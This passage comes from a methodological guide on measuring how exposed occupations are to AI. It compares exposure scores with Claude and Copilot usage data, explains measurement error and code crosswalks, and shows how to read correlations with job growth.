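Raters could agree with one another and all be wrong, so it helps to compare their scores with something other than ratings. *Who Counts as Exposed?* compares five scores with Anthropic's observed exposure across 756 occupations. The correlation was 0.64 for the 2023 ratings and 0.69 for the version of the new index with background material and calibration to Claude usage. The correlations for the other three versions of the index were between 0.60 and 0.66.

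The calibrated index has a small lead, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.009 to 0.081. When Mouchel and colleagues compared rankings instead of scores, all five correlations were between 0.69 and 0.70. The calibrated index therefore ranks occupations no better than the 2023 ratings, but the distances between its scores are closer to the distances in observed exposure.

The feasibility filter in observed exposure is a problem for all these correlations. It sets the score to 0 for every task that GPT-4 rated 0 in 2023, however much people use Claude for it, so the 2023 ratings look right on those tasks.

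The size of this effect can be worked out from a test on 3,391 individual tasks, which the researchers had kept out of the calibration. Of these, 257 count as used, and the other 3,134 do not. The test takes every possible pair of a used task and an unused one and asks how often the score is higher for the used task, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and the 2023 ratings reach 0.77. But 1,528 of the unused tasks have a 2023 rating of 0, and no used task does, so the 2023 ratings win every comparison with those tasks by definition. If they were no better than guessing on the remaining 1,606 unused tasks, they would still reach

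(1,528 + 0.5 × 1,606) ÷ 3,134 = 0.74

Nearly all of the apparent success therefore comes from the filter. Among the 1,863 tasks with a 2023 rating of at least 0.5, where the filter plays no role, the 2023 ratings reach only 0.54, while the four versions of the new index reach 0.64 to 0.67. Part of this gap arises because the 2023 ratings take only two values in this group, 0.5 and 1, but the new index keeps most of its lead when the researchers round its scores to the same steps.

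This doesn't make the 2023 ratings worthless. Anthropic's figures for Claude usage before the filter provide a test that isn't circular. Tasks rated 1 make up about 13.5 percent of all tasks in GPT-4's ratings but receive 68 percent of Claude usage. Tasks rated 0 make up about 45 percent and receive 3 percent. The ratings therefore separate the work for which people rarely use a chatbot from the rest quite well. They are much worse at telling which of the feasible tasks are in regular use. (The 68 percent counts usage, so a few very popular tasks can produce most of it, while the test on pairs counts each task once.)

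Yu draws the same conclusion about another score that mixes feasibility with usage. Because the score is partly based on theoretical exposure, it is not independent evidence that workers have adopted AI.

Data from other sources support the scores somewhat better. Schaal cites a correlation above 0.7 between the Eloundou scores and usage of Microsoft's Copilot. Mouchel and colleagues also tested whether the scores separate physical tasks from other tasks, using a classification that Microsoft researchers made with GPT-5 and checked against human judgments. In the same kind of pair comparison, the 2023 ratings reached 0.82 and the versions of the new index 0.87 to 0.92. This test uses no Claude data, but it covers only the easy part of the problem and does not show which office jobs are more exposed than others.

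We shouldn't expect exposure scores to match usage perfectly, because the rubric is based on whether AI can halve the time a task takes, and people use chatbots for much smaller savings. Of the 1,288 tasks that count as used in the calibration data, the calibrated index rates 304 (24 percent) as not exposed. Most of these involve some drafting or documentation, but the slow part of the task is something else. Both measures can be right when such a task has a score of 0 and many users.

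### Whose use do the logs record?

The customers of one AI product are not a representative sample of workers. The table compares four major groups, using figures from several sources collected in *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026).

| Major group | Share of US employment | Share of Claude conversations, February 2026 | Workers who said they used generative AI at work, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
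| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 47.9% |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 45.2% |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 18.5% |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 11.9% |

The last figure for food preparation covers several service groups together, because the survey had too few respondents in each. Per worker, computer and mathematical workers account for about 120 times as many Claude conversations as food workers, but in the survey they are only four times as likely to use generative AI. Managers are nearly as likely to use it as computer workers, but account for about one-sixteenth as many conversations per worker. Both sources can be right, since a survey counts users and a log counts conversations. One programmer may have a hundred conversations in the time a manager has two, and the manager may also be using a different company's chatbot.

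To find out whether this matters for employment research, Yin and Ogut ran the same calculation with ten usage-based scores. They used American Community Survey records of 13.1 million people from 2015 to 2024 to compare how the chance of being employed changed after 2022 in more exposed and less exposed occupations. It fell by 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points more, depending on the score, in occupations that were one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more exposed. This range excludes the scores that they adjusted to match the workforce.

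Yin and Ogut also found that conversations in the Claude app gave a negative estimate, while requests through the programming interface, which businesses use, gave a positive one. But none of the positive estimates were statistically distinguishable from zero, and they appeared only when the logs were combined with the 2023 ratings. When Yin and Ogut used the shares of conversations directly as the score, both channels gave negative estimates.

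A second comparison uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2024 to 2034. Massenkoff and McCrory had reported that projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure, and that the 2023 ratings alone show no such link. They took this as some support for their score. Yin and Ogut repeated the calculation with other scores:

| Source of the score | Difference in projected ten-year growth for one standard deviation more exposure |
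|---|---|
| Copilot usage | −1.50 points |
| Observed exposure, as published | −0.70 points |
| Observed exposure, reweighted to the workforce | −0.38 points |
| Claude app conversations, December 2024 | +0.43 points (not significant) |
| Claude app conversations, February 2026 | −0.68 points |
| Worker survey | +1.67 points |
| ChatGPT usage | +1.74 points |

The range is wide enough that a writer could support almost any claim about AI and projected growth by picking a score. But some of it comes from differences in the data's coverage and detail rather than in who uses which product. The worker survey covers only 270 occupations, compared with 785 for Copilot. The public ChatGPT data exist only for broad groups, so every occupation in a group received the same value.

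Yin and Ogut's reweighting, which cuts the association from 0.70 to 0.38 points, divides each occupation's score by the ratio of its share of conversations to its share of employment. Suppose one occupation has a score of 0.60, with 2 percent of conversations and 0.5 percent of jobs. Its ratio is 4, so its new score is 0.15. Another has a score of 0.10, with 1 percent of conversations and 2 percent of jobs. Its ratio is 0.5, so its new score is 0.20, and it now ranks as more exposed than the first. In the real data, the adjustment puts customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers at the top of the ranking and moves statistical assistants down 340 places.

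This correction makes sense for a score that rises in proportion to an occupation's share of conversations, which is how Yin and Ogut describe observed exposure. The published method instead uses a threshold of 100 observations, so a task with 100,000 gets the same credit as a task with 100 if their automated shares are the same. Dividing by the occupation's popularity on the platform therefore corrects for an advantage that most popular occupations never received, and it raises the scores of occupations that are simply large. This is probably why cashiers rank near the top. The 0.38 shows how sensitive the association is to one adjustment, but it is not a corrected estimate of the 0.70.

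The mix of customers still affects observed exposure, through the threshold of 100 observations per task. Suppose workers in two occupations use AI equally often for a task unique to their occupation, but Claude's records contain one observation for every 1,000 workers in the first occupation and one for every 10,000 in the second, whose employers bought a different chatbot. With 500,000 workers in each occupation, the first task has 500 observations and the second has 50, so only the first counts. Size has a similar effect, because a small occupation needs more use per worker to reach 100. Customers also affect the automated share, since all requests through the programming interface count as automated. When Massenkoff and McCrory tried other thresholds and weights, the ranking of occupations barely changed, but every version relied on the same customers. A better test would divide each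 task's count by the number of people who do the task before applying the threshold, or use logs from several companies.

Surveys of workers avoid some of these problems because they also reach people who don't use AI. Yin and Ogut summarise a comparison by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin, David Deming and Tyler Schumacher of their US survey with chat logs. Researchers sorting OpenAI chats by task assigned more than 15 percent to "Edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6 percent of workers are in occupations with that task. The most common 5 percent of tasks account for 57 percent of use in the chat logs but 19 percent in the survey, and the correlation between the two kinds of measure is below 0.4. Such mismatches affect observed exposure too, because a chat matched to the wrong task still counts towards that task's 100 observations.

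Surveys also have weaknesses. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes its survey as nationally representative, but it is an online survey weighted to match the population, not a random sample of workers. Respondents may forget or misjudge how they use AI. Most of the 800 occupations have too few respondents for a reliable figure, so such a survey is better suited to checking whether a log-based score puts the major occupation groups in a plausible order.

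### How old is the score?

The 2023 ratings are still widely used. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that a single set of scores underlies the vast majority of the headline-making studies on AI and white-collar jobs. Mouchel and colleagues write that the ratings remain in use partly because nobody designed the measurement to be repeated. Lund and colleagues write that the ratings describe what a language model could do in early 2023, for American jobs, on tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that these limits make one another worse.

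Whether an old score is a problem depends on the date of the outcome. A rating from 2023 is a reasonable guide to the tools employers could buy that year, so it may suit a study of hiring in 2023. It is much less suitable for a study of hiring in 2026, because AI agents can now do some of the tasks that received only half credit in 2023. A score newer than the outcome has the opposite problem. If a study uses logs from 2026 to explain job losses in 2023, the high-scoring occupations may include some where AI wasn't yet useful when the losses happened.

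Having a new model apply the old rubric does not solve this. Yin and colleagues warn that it introduces a systematic bias relative to the original scores. Both the technology and the rater have changed, so a higher score could mean that AI can do more or that the new rater gives higher scores. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, scores from an older and a newer version of the same model correlated at 0.54 for Llama and 0.36 for Nova, lower than the 0.68 between two current models from different companies. Having a single model rate every task twice, once for a description of the AI systems of 2023 and once for those of today, can separate the two effects. The difference then comes from the description, although the model may be a poor judge of what either set of systems can do.

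Scores based on usage go out of date quickly. Yin and Ogut compared Claude usage in December 2024 and February 2026 and found that 42 percent of occupations had moved to a different quarter of the ranking, even though the rank correlation was 0.85. The estimated employment decline after 2022 was 0.12 percentage points when they used conversation shares from December 2024 as the score, and 0.22 when they used those from February 2026. The larger estimate cannot reflect more job losses from AI, because the employment data ended in 2024 in both cases. With a formula closer to Anthropic's, the estimate instead fell from 0.11 with the December 2024 logs to 0.08 with the February 2026 logs. A table that uses such a score should therefore give the month of the logs as well as the name of the index.

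### What errors in a score do to a slope

Every score contains some error, and its effect on a result depends on the kind of error. The simplest kind is random. Suppose an occupation's true exposure is E, its outcome is

Y = a + bE + e

and e stands for everything else that affects the outcome. Researchers cannot observe E, so they use a score X = E + u, where the error u is unrelated to E and to e. The slope of a line fitted to X and Y is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Since u is unrelated to Y, the covariance is still b × var(E). But the variance of X is now var(E) + var(u), so

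estimated slope = b × var(E) ÷ (var(E) + var(u))

The fraction after b is the score's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from true exposure. If var(E) is 0.07 and var(u) is 0.03, the reliability is 0.07 ÷ 0.10 = 0.7. If the true slope is −10, meaning that a fully exposed occupation grows 10 points less than an unexposed one, the estimate will be about −7. Random error spreads the dots on a scatterplot sideways but not up or down, which flattens the line. Adding more occupations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to −10.

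If two raters make independent errors of the same size, the correlation between their scores equals the reliability of each score. With a correlation of 0.7, a researcher could divide the slope of −7 by 0.7 and recover −10. Averaging the scores of several such raters raises the reliability. With three raters whose reliability is 0.7, the average has a reliability of 3 × 0.7 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.7) = 0.875. But language models may not make independent errors, because they learn from much of the same text and may share the same wrong ideas about what a paralegal does. In that case, the correlation between their scores overstates the reliability.

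Random error makes a true association look weaker, so researchers sometimes treat their estimates as conservative. That is only safe if the error is unrelated to true exposure, and for these scores it usually isn't. A task with a true value of 0 can only receive a score that is too high, and a task with a true value of 1 can only receive one that is too low. Such errors push the scores towards the middle. To allow for this, write X = λE + v, where λ (lambda) shows how much the score stretches or squeezes the true differences between occupations and v is the remaining error, which is unrelated to E and e. The slope is then

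b × λ × var(E) ÷ (λ² × var(E) + var(v))

If the score halves all true differences and has no other error, λ is 0.5 and the slope is 2b, so a true slope of −10 would be estimated as −20. A score that doubles the true differences gives a slope of 0.5b. If the score that halves them also has random error, with var(v) at a tenth of var(E), the slope is still 0.5b ÷ 0.35, or about 1.4b. Yin and Ogut use this formula to explain why platforms with different customers lead to different estimates. Measuring every score in standard deviations, as they do, removes the effect of stretching or shrinking the differences but not the effect of v.

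In this formula, however, the estimate has the same sign as b whenever λ is positive. For the sign to change, the error must also be related to the other influences on the outcome. For example, two occupations might both have a true exposure of 0.6. One has many early adopters of AI and gets a score of 0.8 from the usage logs, while the other gets 0.4. The occupation with the early adopters grows by 10 percent for reasons unrelated to AI, and the other shrinks by 6 percent. The line through these two points rises by 4 percentage points of growth for every 0.1 increase in the score, even though true exposure is the same in both occupations.

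Ratings can have a similar problem if raters respond to how much thinking a job seems to involve. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* raises this possibility for both Felten's and Eloundou's scores. Averaging several raters doesn't remove an error they all share, and sampling more conversations from the same customers only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong slope.

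## Matching scores to wages, employment and other job data

Matching exposure scores to wage or employment data means joining files that different organisations built for different purposes. A researcher's choices in joining them can change an occupation's score, or cause some jobs to be counted twice and others to be dropped from the table, without any error message.

### Choosing the outcome

Wages and employment in most tables come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a survey of employers by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Unemployment figures come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of households, and some studies use the larger but annual American Community Survey (ACS).

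| Source | What it counts | Occupation codes | Comparing years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEWS | Jobs held by employees | About 830 SOC categories | BLS advises against it |
| CPS | People, including the self-employed and unemployed | Census codes | Monthly, but with few respondents per occupation |
| ACS | People, including the self-employed | Census codes | Yearly, with many more respondents |
| BLS projections | Jobs, including self-employment | 831 occupations | A forecast from one base year |
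| Payroll records | Employees of one payroll company's clients | Codes assigned from job titles | Monthly, often for a fixed set of firms |
| Job postings | Advertisements | Codes assigned by software | Continuous, but posting habits change |

The OEWS leaves out the self-employed, private households and most of agriculture, so its figures for translators and illustrators exclude freelancers. If AI took work only from freelancers, the OEWS would show no change.

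According to BLS's *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates*, the survey draws on a sample of 1.1 million establishments, about 66 percent of which responded. For each employer without data, BLS estimates staffing and pay from about ten similar employers that responded. The pay figures include tips and commissions but not overtime or benefits. Annual pay is usually the hourly wage multiplied by 2,080 hours. An occupation with a median of $15 an hour is therefore listed at $31,200 a year, even if most people in it work half time and earn $15,600.

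Estimates for small occupations are noisy. BLS publishes relative standard errors for employment and mean wages, which measure this noise. If an occupation has an estimated 2,000 jobs and a relative standard error of 10 percent, the true number could easily be anywhere from 1,600 to 2,400. Unless a researcher weights by employment, that occupation counts as much in a correlation as customer service representatives, who hold 2.7 million jobs.

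The CPS covers the civilian population aged 16 and over outside institutions, and BLS's *Class of worker* lists the self-employed and unpaid family workers among the groups it reports. It counts people, so someone with two jobs appears once in the CPS and twice in the OEWS. The problem with small occupations is much worse in the CPS. If each respondent represents 2,500 workers, an occupation with 20,000 workers has about eight respondents, and one more unemployed respondent raises its measured unemployment rate by 12.5 percentage points. Researchers who use the CPS therefore usually pool occupations into a few exposure groups instead of plotting each one.

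The BLS projections aren't an independent check on the OEWS, because BLS builds them largely from it. BLS adds self-employed workers from the CPS, using a crosswalk to distribute them across occupations (*Employment Projections Data Overview*). The projections also include judgements about AI. In its August 2026 release, BLS projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, partly because of automation tools that use AI. It also expects generative AI to limit demand for some arts and design jobs. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) describes the occupational case studies BLS uses to account for such effects. BLS recommends focusing on the direction and relative size of the projected changes more than on exact values.

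Payroll records are more recent and more detailed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees up to June 2026. But the sample follows the same firms throughout, so it includes only firms that survived and stayed with ADP, and its employment grew faster than in national statistics. It also over-represents large firms, manufacturers and occupations with high AI exposure. Its trends describe these firms well but may be weaker or stronger elsewhere.

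Researchers use job postings to study hiring partly because the government's survey of job openings does not break openings down by occupation. However, an employer may post a job and not hire anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs that they are less intent on filling. Software also assigns each posting an occupation, which can be wrong. LinkUp, a supplier of postings data, reports that its occupation codes are right at least 85 percent of the time, and it does not code postings written mostly in languages other than English.

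Suppose postings for exposed occupations fall by 20 percent while postings for an equally large group of other occupations stay level. If 15 percent of the postings in each group belong in the other, the measured change is −17 percent for the exposed group and −3 percent for the rest, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. Real errors probably shrink the gap less, since software is more likely to confuse two kinds of clerk, with similar exposure, than a clerk and a roofer.

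### Why one year of OEWS data is hard to compare with the next

BLS does not encourage researchers to use the OEWS for comparisons over time, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* gives several reasons. One is that each edition pools survey data collected in six half-yearly rounds over three years. BLS adjusts total employment to the current date but assumes that the mix of occupations within industries changes slowly.

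If every employer cut an occupation's share of its staff by 30 percent between November 2024 and May 2025, the May 2025 estimate would fall by only about 5 percent, because only one of the six survey rounds behind it would include the cut. The estimate would be down about 15 percent in May 2026, about 25 percent in May 2027 and the full 30 percent in May 2028.

Consecutive editions also share four of their six rounds. Between the May 2024 and May 2025 editions, the rounds of November 2024 and May 2025 replaced those of November 2021 and May 2022. The apparent one-year change is therefore roughly a third of the change in staffing over three years, and part of it may have happened before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. This applies to the 0.2 percent fall in 18 exposed occupations in the year to May 2025, which newspapers reported as a change during that year.

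Occupation codes and methods have changed as well. The May 2019 and May 2020 editions mix 2010 and 2018 SOC codes. The May 2021 edition was the first to use only 2018 codes, and it introduced a new method for estimating employment and wages. BLS changed how it processes wages again in May 2022. There are no figures for data scientists before May 2021. A researcher comparing May 2019 with May 2025 would have to deal with all of these changes. Starting in May 2022 avoids most of them but leaves no data that clearly predate the pandemic.

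### Bringing the codes together

Scores and outcomes often use different codes, and a researcher may need up to three conversions to join them.

The first conversion is from O\*NET's eight-digit codes to six-digit SOC codes. O\*NET rates chief executives (11-1011.00) and chief sustainability officers (11-1011.03) separately, but job data have only one row, 11-1011, for both. O\*NET doesn't record how many people work in each specialty, so most researchers take a simple average, as Yu did. That gives chief sustainability officers, a small specialty, half the weight in the combined score. Where O\*NET rates the general occupation separately, using only that rating is a reasonable alternative.

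The second conversion is between the 2010 and 2018 versions of the SOC. The AIOE uses 2010 codes, while current wage data use 2018 codes. BLS's *Explanatory note on the crosswalk* (2017) gives an example of each of the two complications. The 2018 version split public relations and fundraising managers into two occupations, and it merged librarians with audio-visual and multimedia collections specialists. The crosswalk marks a split with # and a merger with ##, and the occupations concerned appear on several lines. Here is an invented crosswalk with one of each:

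| 2010 occupation | Score | Jobs | 2018 occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and catering managers # | 0.70 | 40,000 | Event managers |
| Event and catering managers # | 0.70 | 40,000 | Catering managers |
| Records clerks | 0.90 | 10,000 | Records workers ## |
| Archive technicians | 0.30 | 90,000 | Records workers ## |

After the split, event managers and catering managers both get 0.70. Perhaps event managers deserve 0.80 and catering managers 0.40, but the old score can't show that. The merged occupation needs a single score, and there are two obvious ways to calculate it:

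simple average: (0.90 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.60

employment-weighted average: (0.90 × 10,000 + 0.30 × 90,000) ÷ 100,000 = 0.36

With a cutoff of 0.5, the choice of average determines whether 100,000 records workers count as exposed. The weighted average is better here because it describes the typical worker in the merged occupation. It requires employment counts under the old codes, and the last OEWS edition entirely on 2010 codes is from May 2018, so the weights reflect the job mix at that time.

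The jobs column adds up to 180,000, although there are only 140,000 jobs, because the split occupation appears twice. Carrying employment through the crosswalk this way counts some jobs twice. The resulting total is larger than the published one, so it makes sense to compare totals before and after each join. Summing the raw OEWS file causes a similar error, because it lists major groups alongside the detailed occupations they contain.

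The direction of the conversion also matters. ADP's records use 2010 codes, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues converted the scores of Eloundou and colleagues from 2018 codes back to 2010 codes. Converting in that direction turns the split in the invented example into a merger. If event managers score 0.80 and have 30,000 jobs, and catering managers score 0.40 and have 10,000, the old occupation gets 0.60 by a simple average and 0.70 by an average weighted by jobs. Records clerks and archive technicians both get the records workers' score.

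When a table covers several years, outcomes such as wages and employment also need converting to a single set of occupation codes. If occupations are merged, their employment can be summed and their mean wages averaged, weighted by employment. Medians are harder, because the median of a merged occupation depends on how individual wages are distributed. If an occupation was split, as with event and catering managers, it is usually safest to treat the two halves as one occupation in every year. This loses some detail but avoids guessing how many of the old jobs belonged to each half.

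The third conversion is from SOC codes to the Census codes used in the CPS and ACS, which often combine several SOC occupations. Employment-weighted averages suit this step too. Some ready-made files exist, such as the Claude Pepper Center's *Census 2010 Occupation Code-Occupational Information Network (O\*NET) 26.1 Data* (2022), but that one reflects O\*NET as of January 2022. Matching by title instead of code loses much more data. When Yu matched a CPS table to SOC titles that were identical apart from punctuation and similar differences, only 244 occupations had complete data, and they held 72 percent of the employment in the main sample. Even when the titles are identical, the two systems may define the occupation differently.

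### Following the lost rows

Every join can remove occupations that have no partner in the other file. Yu's study reports the count at each step:

| Step | Occupations | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed O\*NET occupations with usable ratings | 911 | |
| Averaged to six-digit codes | 786 | Specialties merged, so no occupation was lost |
| Working-condition ratings and both exposure scores | 781 | 5 lacked one or the other |
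| Overall working-conditions score | 780 | Loan interviewers and clerks had no usable hazard ratings |
| Employment | 754 | 26 had no usable figure |
| Wages and other controls | 736 | 18 lacked at least one |

The final 754 occupations leave out about 11 million jobs, or 8 percent of national employment. Some of these jobs are missing even from the first row of the table because they fall in one of SOC's many "all other" categories, such as "Managers, All Other", for workers who fit no specific occupation. O\*NET lists these categories but has no data for them as a whole, so they have no score of their own.

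Other occupations drop out because the OEWS combines them. For example, it publishes one row for buyers and purchasing agents, where SOC has three occupations. A join on exact codes matches none of the three, although averaging their scores first would keep the row. BLS also withholds some estimates because of quality or confidentiality. These are probably the main reasons 26 occupations in Yu's data had no employment figure.

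Matching scores to wages removes a different set of jobs. The OEWS gives only an hourly wage for some entertainers, because few of them work full time all year. When an occupation's median wage is above a fixed ceiling, as it is for several kinds of surgeon, the OEWS prints a symbol instead of the number. Treating the symbols as missing data drops occupations from the top of the pay range, which matters a great deal if the outcome is pay.

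Losing rows becomes a particular problem when a researcher compares models. Take five invented occupations:

| Occupation | Score | Employment growth | Annual wage published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2% | Yes |
| B | 0.3 | 2% | Yes |
| C | 0.5 | 2% | Yes |
| D | 0.7 | 2% | Yes |
| E | 0.9 | −8% | No |

A line fitted to all five occupations falls by 10 points of growth for each point of exposure. If the researcher then adds wages as a control, the software drops occupation E without warning, and the slope becomes zero. This doesn't show that wages explain the association, because any control missing for E would have had the same effect. The researcher can avoid the problem by fitting every model, including those without controls, to only the occupations that have data for every variable.

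Yu kept the sample fixed at 736 occupations. Before any controls, the coefficient for exposure to language models was −0.343 in this sample and −0.350 in the sample of 754, so losing 18 occupations made little difference in this case. Because the sample was fixed, later changes in the coefficient must come from the controls. It is still worth checking which occupations were dropped, since the results no longer describe them.

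Some exposure tables estimate missing scores instead of dropping the occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated at least one missing score for 75 of the 831 occupations in its table, which keeps occupations such as the "all other" categories in the data. But the agency's estimates rely partly on the occupation's major group, so an estimated score can make an occupation look more like others in its group than it is. Rerunning the correlation without those 75 occupations is a useful check.

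Short lists also lose rows in matching. Slides from the Chicago Fed compare 80 occupations from Microsoft's work on Copilot usage with Frey and Osborne's automation risks, and 73 of them had a match. Such rankings often consist of the most and least exposed occupations, in which case a few missing ones can change the average for a whole group.

### Matching people to occupations

Payroll and household data describe individuals, so someone has to assign each person an occupation before matching them to a score. Job titles can be ambiguous, and some jobs combine two occupations. When a job combines two, the federal coding rule assigns the worker to the one that requires more skill, and considers time spent only if the skill levels are about equal. A worker who answers phones for six hours a day and keeps the accounts for two could therefore count as a bookkeeper and get that occupation's exposure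 score.

In the CPS, unemployed people report their previous job, and Massenkoff and McCrory used that job to give them an exposure score in their study for Anthropic. An occupation's unemployment rate is therefore the share of people in it, or last in it, who are out of work. A programmer who is laid off, drives a delivery van for two months and then loses that job counts towards unemployment among drivers.

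Unemployment rates by occupation leave out people looking for a first job, because they have no previous occupation. Suppose 1,000 graduates a year want to become programmers, and employers who used to hire 900 of them now hire 600. Whether the extra 300 are unemployed, take other work or return to university, the unemployment rate for programmers does not rise. If AI reduces the hiring of beginners, the effect is therefore easy to miss in a table of unemployment by occupation.

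Massenkoff and McCrory avoided this problem by following the same respondents from month to month and counting how many aged 22 to 25 started a new job in a more or a less exposed occupation. They warn that surveys may measure job changes less reliably. Even rare errors could matter, because only about 2 percent of young people start a job in a less exposed occupation in a given month. If errors created a false job start for one person in 200, they would inflate that rate by a quarter.

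Payroll records don't rely on people's memory, but they can be incomplete. Job titles are missing for roughly 30 percent of the ADP sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled these gaps where they could with the same worker's most recent occupation code, or the next one if there was no earlier code. This works well for someone in a steady job whose title is missing for a few months. However, it can put a promotion or a change of occupation in the wrong month, and workers who never have a title remain without a code.

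They report that their main descriptive findings hardly depend on this step. In a later version of the paper, they improved their crosswalk and found similar results overall, though estimates that compare workers within the same firm changed more than the raw trends did. Coding problems can therefore affect estimates even in a dataset of millions of workers.

### What a table's notes should state

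The Bureau of Labor Statistics tells readers what its exposure categories depend on, including the set of occupations, the source scores, the crosswalks and the treatment of missing values. A table that adds an outcome needs the same details for the outcome, along with its date and the number of rows left after each join. For Yu's study, a sufficient note could read:

The exposure scores are GPT-4's beta ratings from 2023 and the AIOE from 2021, converted from 2010 to 2018 SOC codes. Where several specialties or old codes fall under one occupation, its score is the simple average of theirs. Working conditions come from O\*NET 31.0, released in August 2026. Employment and median annual wages come from the May 2021 OEWS, which covers only employees. The dataset has 786 six-digit occupations. Of these, 754 have both exposure scores, a working-conditions score and employment, and they account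 for 92 percent of jobs. All controls are available for 736 occupations, and every model in the comparison of controls uses those 736. Missing values are not filled in, so 25 occupations without some of the working-condition ratings have a working-conditions score based on the rest.

According to this note, the employment figures were already five years old when the O\*NET file came out. They also come from an edition of the OEWS with lower response rates than usual, because the pandemic made it hard to collect data from employers. These problems matter little for comparing the hazards faced by roofers and accountants, whose jobs differ in much the same way every year, but they would matter a lot if someone reused the file to study which occupations have grown since ChatGPT's release.

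## Reading a correlation coefficient across occupations

Once every occupation has a score and an outcome, most people summarize the two columns with a single number, the correlation coefficient. Two tables can have the same coefficient even if a given difference in exposure goes with a ten times larger difference in job growth in one than in the other. The coefficient for a single table can also change a lot depending on how you weight or group its occupations.

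### What r, r squared and the slope measure

The usual coefficient is Pearson's r:

r = covariance of score and outcome ÷ (standard deviation of score × standard deviation of outcome)

The covariance is calculated by multiplying each occupation's difference from the average score by its difference from the average outcome, then averaging the products. It is positive if occupations with above-average scores tend to have above-average outcomes. The correlation coefficient, r, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which measure the typical distance from each average. This division cancels the units, so r is the same whether pay is in dollars or euros, and it always lies between −1 and 1.

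The slope of the fitted line keeps the units:

slope = r × standard deviation of outcome ÷ standard deviation of score

In an invented table, r is −0.15, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and ten-year job growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The slope of the regression line is −0.15 × 10 ÷ 0.2 = −7.5 points for a full unit of score, or −0.75 points for every 0.1. The line predicts that an occupation scoring 0.8 will grow 4.5 points less than one scoring 0.2. That difference sounds large enough to mention in career advice.

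The square of r is the share of the variation in growth that the line accounts for, here 0.0225, or about 2 percent. If you guess average growth for every occupation, you will typically be off by 10 points, and using the exposure score reduces that to 10 × √(1 − 0.0225) = 9.9 points. If both measures follow a bell curve and you pick two occupations at random, the more exposed one grows less about 55 percent of the time.

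The typical error shrinks slowly as r rises:

| r (either sign) | r squared | Typical error, starting from 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2% | 9.9 |
| 0.30 | 9% | 9.5 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 8.7 |
| 0.73 | 53% | 6.8 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 4.4 |

The correlation of 0.73 comes from *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which scored occupations using conversations that people in the United States had with Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 and compared the scores with the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. That is close agreement for this field, but it leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained. Proofreaders and software developers, for example, scored higher on Copilot use than the older ratings would suggest.

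r also depends on which occupations are in the table. Suppose a researcher keeps only office occupations, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the slope and the scatter around the line stay the same. Then r falls from −0.15 to about −0.08, although a difference of 0.1 in exposure still goes with 0.75 points of growth. The slope has the opposite weakness, since it changes when a rater stretches or squeezes the whole scale, while r does not. A table that reports r, the slope and the two standard deviations lets readers work out whatever they need.

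### Ranks, outliers and zeros

A single unusual occupation can determine r in a small table:

| Invented occupation | Score | Job growth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 4% |
| B | 0.2 | 3% |
| C | 0.3 | 2% |
| D | 0.4 | 1% |
| E | 0.5 | 20% |

For all five occupations, r is 0.6, but without E it is −1. Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank and calculates r from the ranks. Counting from the lowest, the growth figures have ranks 4, 3, 2, 1 and 5, and their correlation with the score ranks is 0. E still affects the result, but it is now only one rank above A instead of 16 points above it.

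Real growth figures have outliers like this. According to TechInformed, BLS projects that employment of data scientists will rise by 35 percent from 2025 to 2035, while employment in all occupations will rise by just under 4 percent. With 800 rows, one such occupation affects the correlation much less than E does here, unless the researcher weights by employment and the outlier employs many people.

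Ranks leave out the distances between occupations' scores, which sometimes matter. The calibrated index in *Who Counts as Exposed?* and GPT-4's ratings from 2023 have a Spearman correlation above 0.9 but a Pearson correlation of only 0.85, so they put occupations in much the same order but differ more in how far apart they place them.

Both coefficients can understate a relationship that changes direction, such as exposure that rises with pay over most of the range and then drops at the top. In the Copilot data, Tomlinson and colleagues found a stronger correlation between score and pay without the best-paid 10 percent of workers. A likely reason is that some of the best-paid work scores low. Managers average 0.13 and healthcare practitioners 0.12, compared with 0.26 for office and administrative workers.

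Scores with many zeros cause a different problem. About 30 percent of workers have an observed exposure of zero. In a made-up example with 800 occupations, 300 score zero and grow by 4 percent on average. The other 500 have scores averaging 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and grow by 2 percent on average. Among these 500, growth is unrelated to exposure. A line fitted to all 800 still slopes downward, by 0.4 percentage points for every 0.1 of score, entirely because the occupations that score zero grow faster than the rest. A reader would wrongly conclude that moving from 0.3 to 0.4 goes with slower growth. Using ranks does not help much, because all 300 zeros share one rank. It is better to report the gap in average growth between the two groups and, separately, the slope among the occupations that score above zero.

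### Exposure and projected job growth

Massenkoff and McCrory found that occupations with higher observed exposure have lower projected job growth in BLS's figures for 2024 to 2034. In their employment-weighted fit, projected growth is 0.6 points lower for every 10 additional points of exposure. The beta score has no such link to projected growth.

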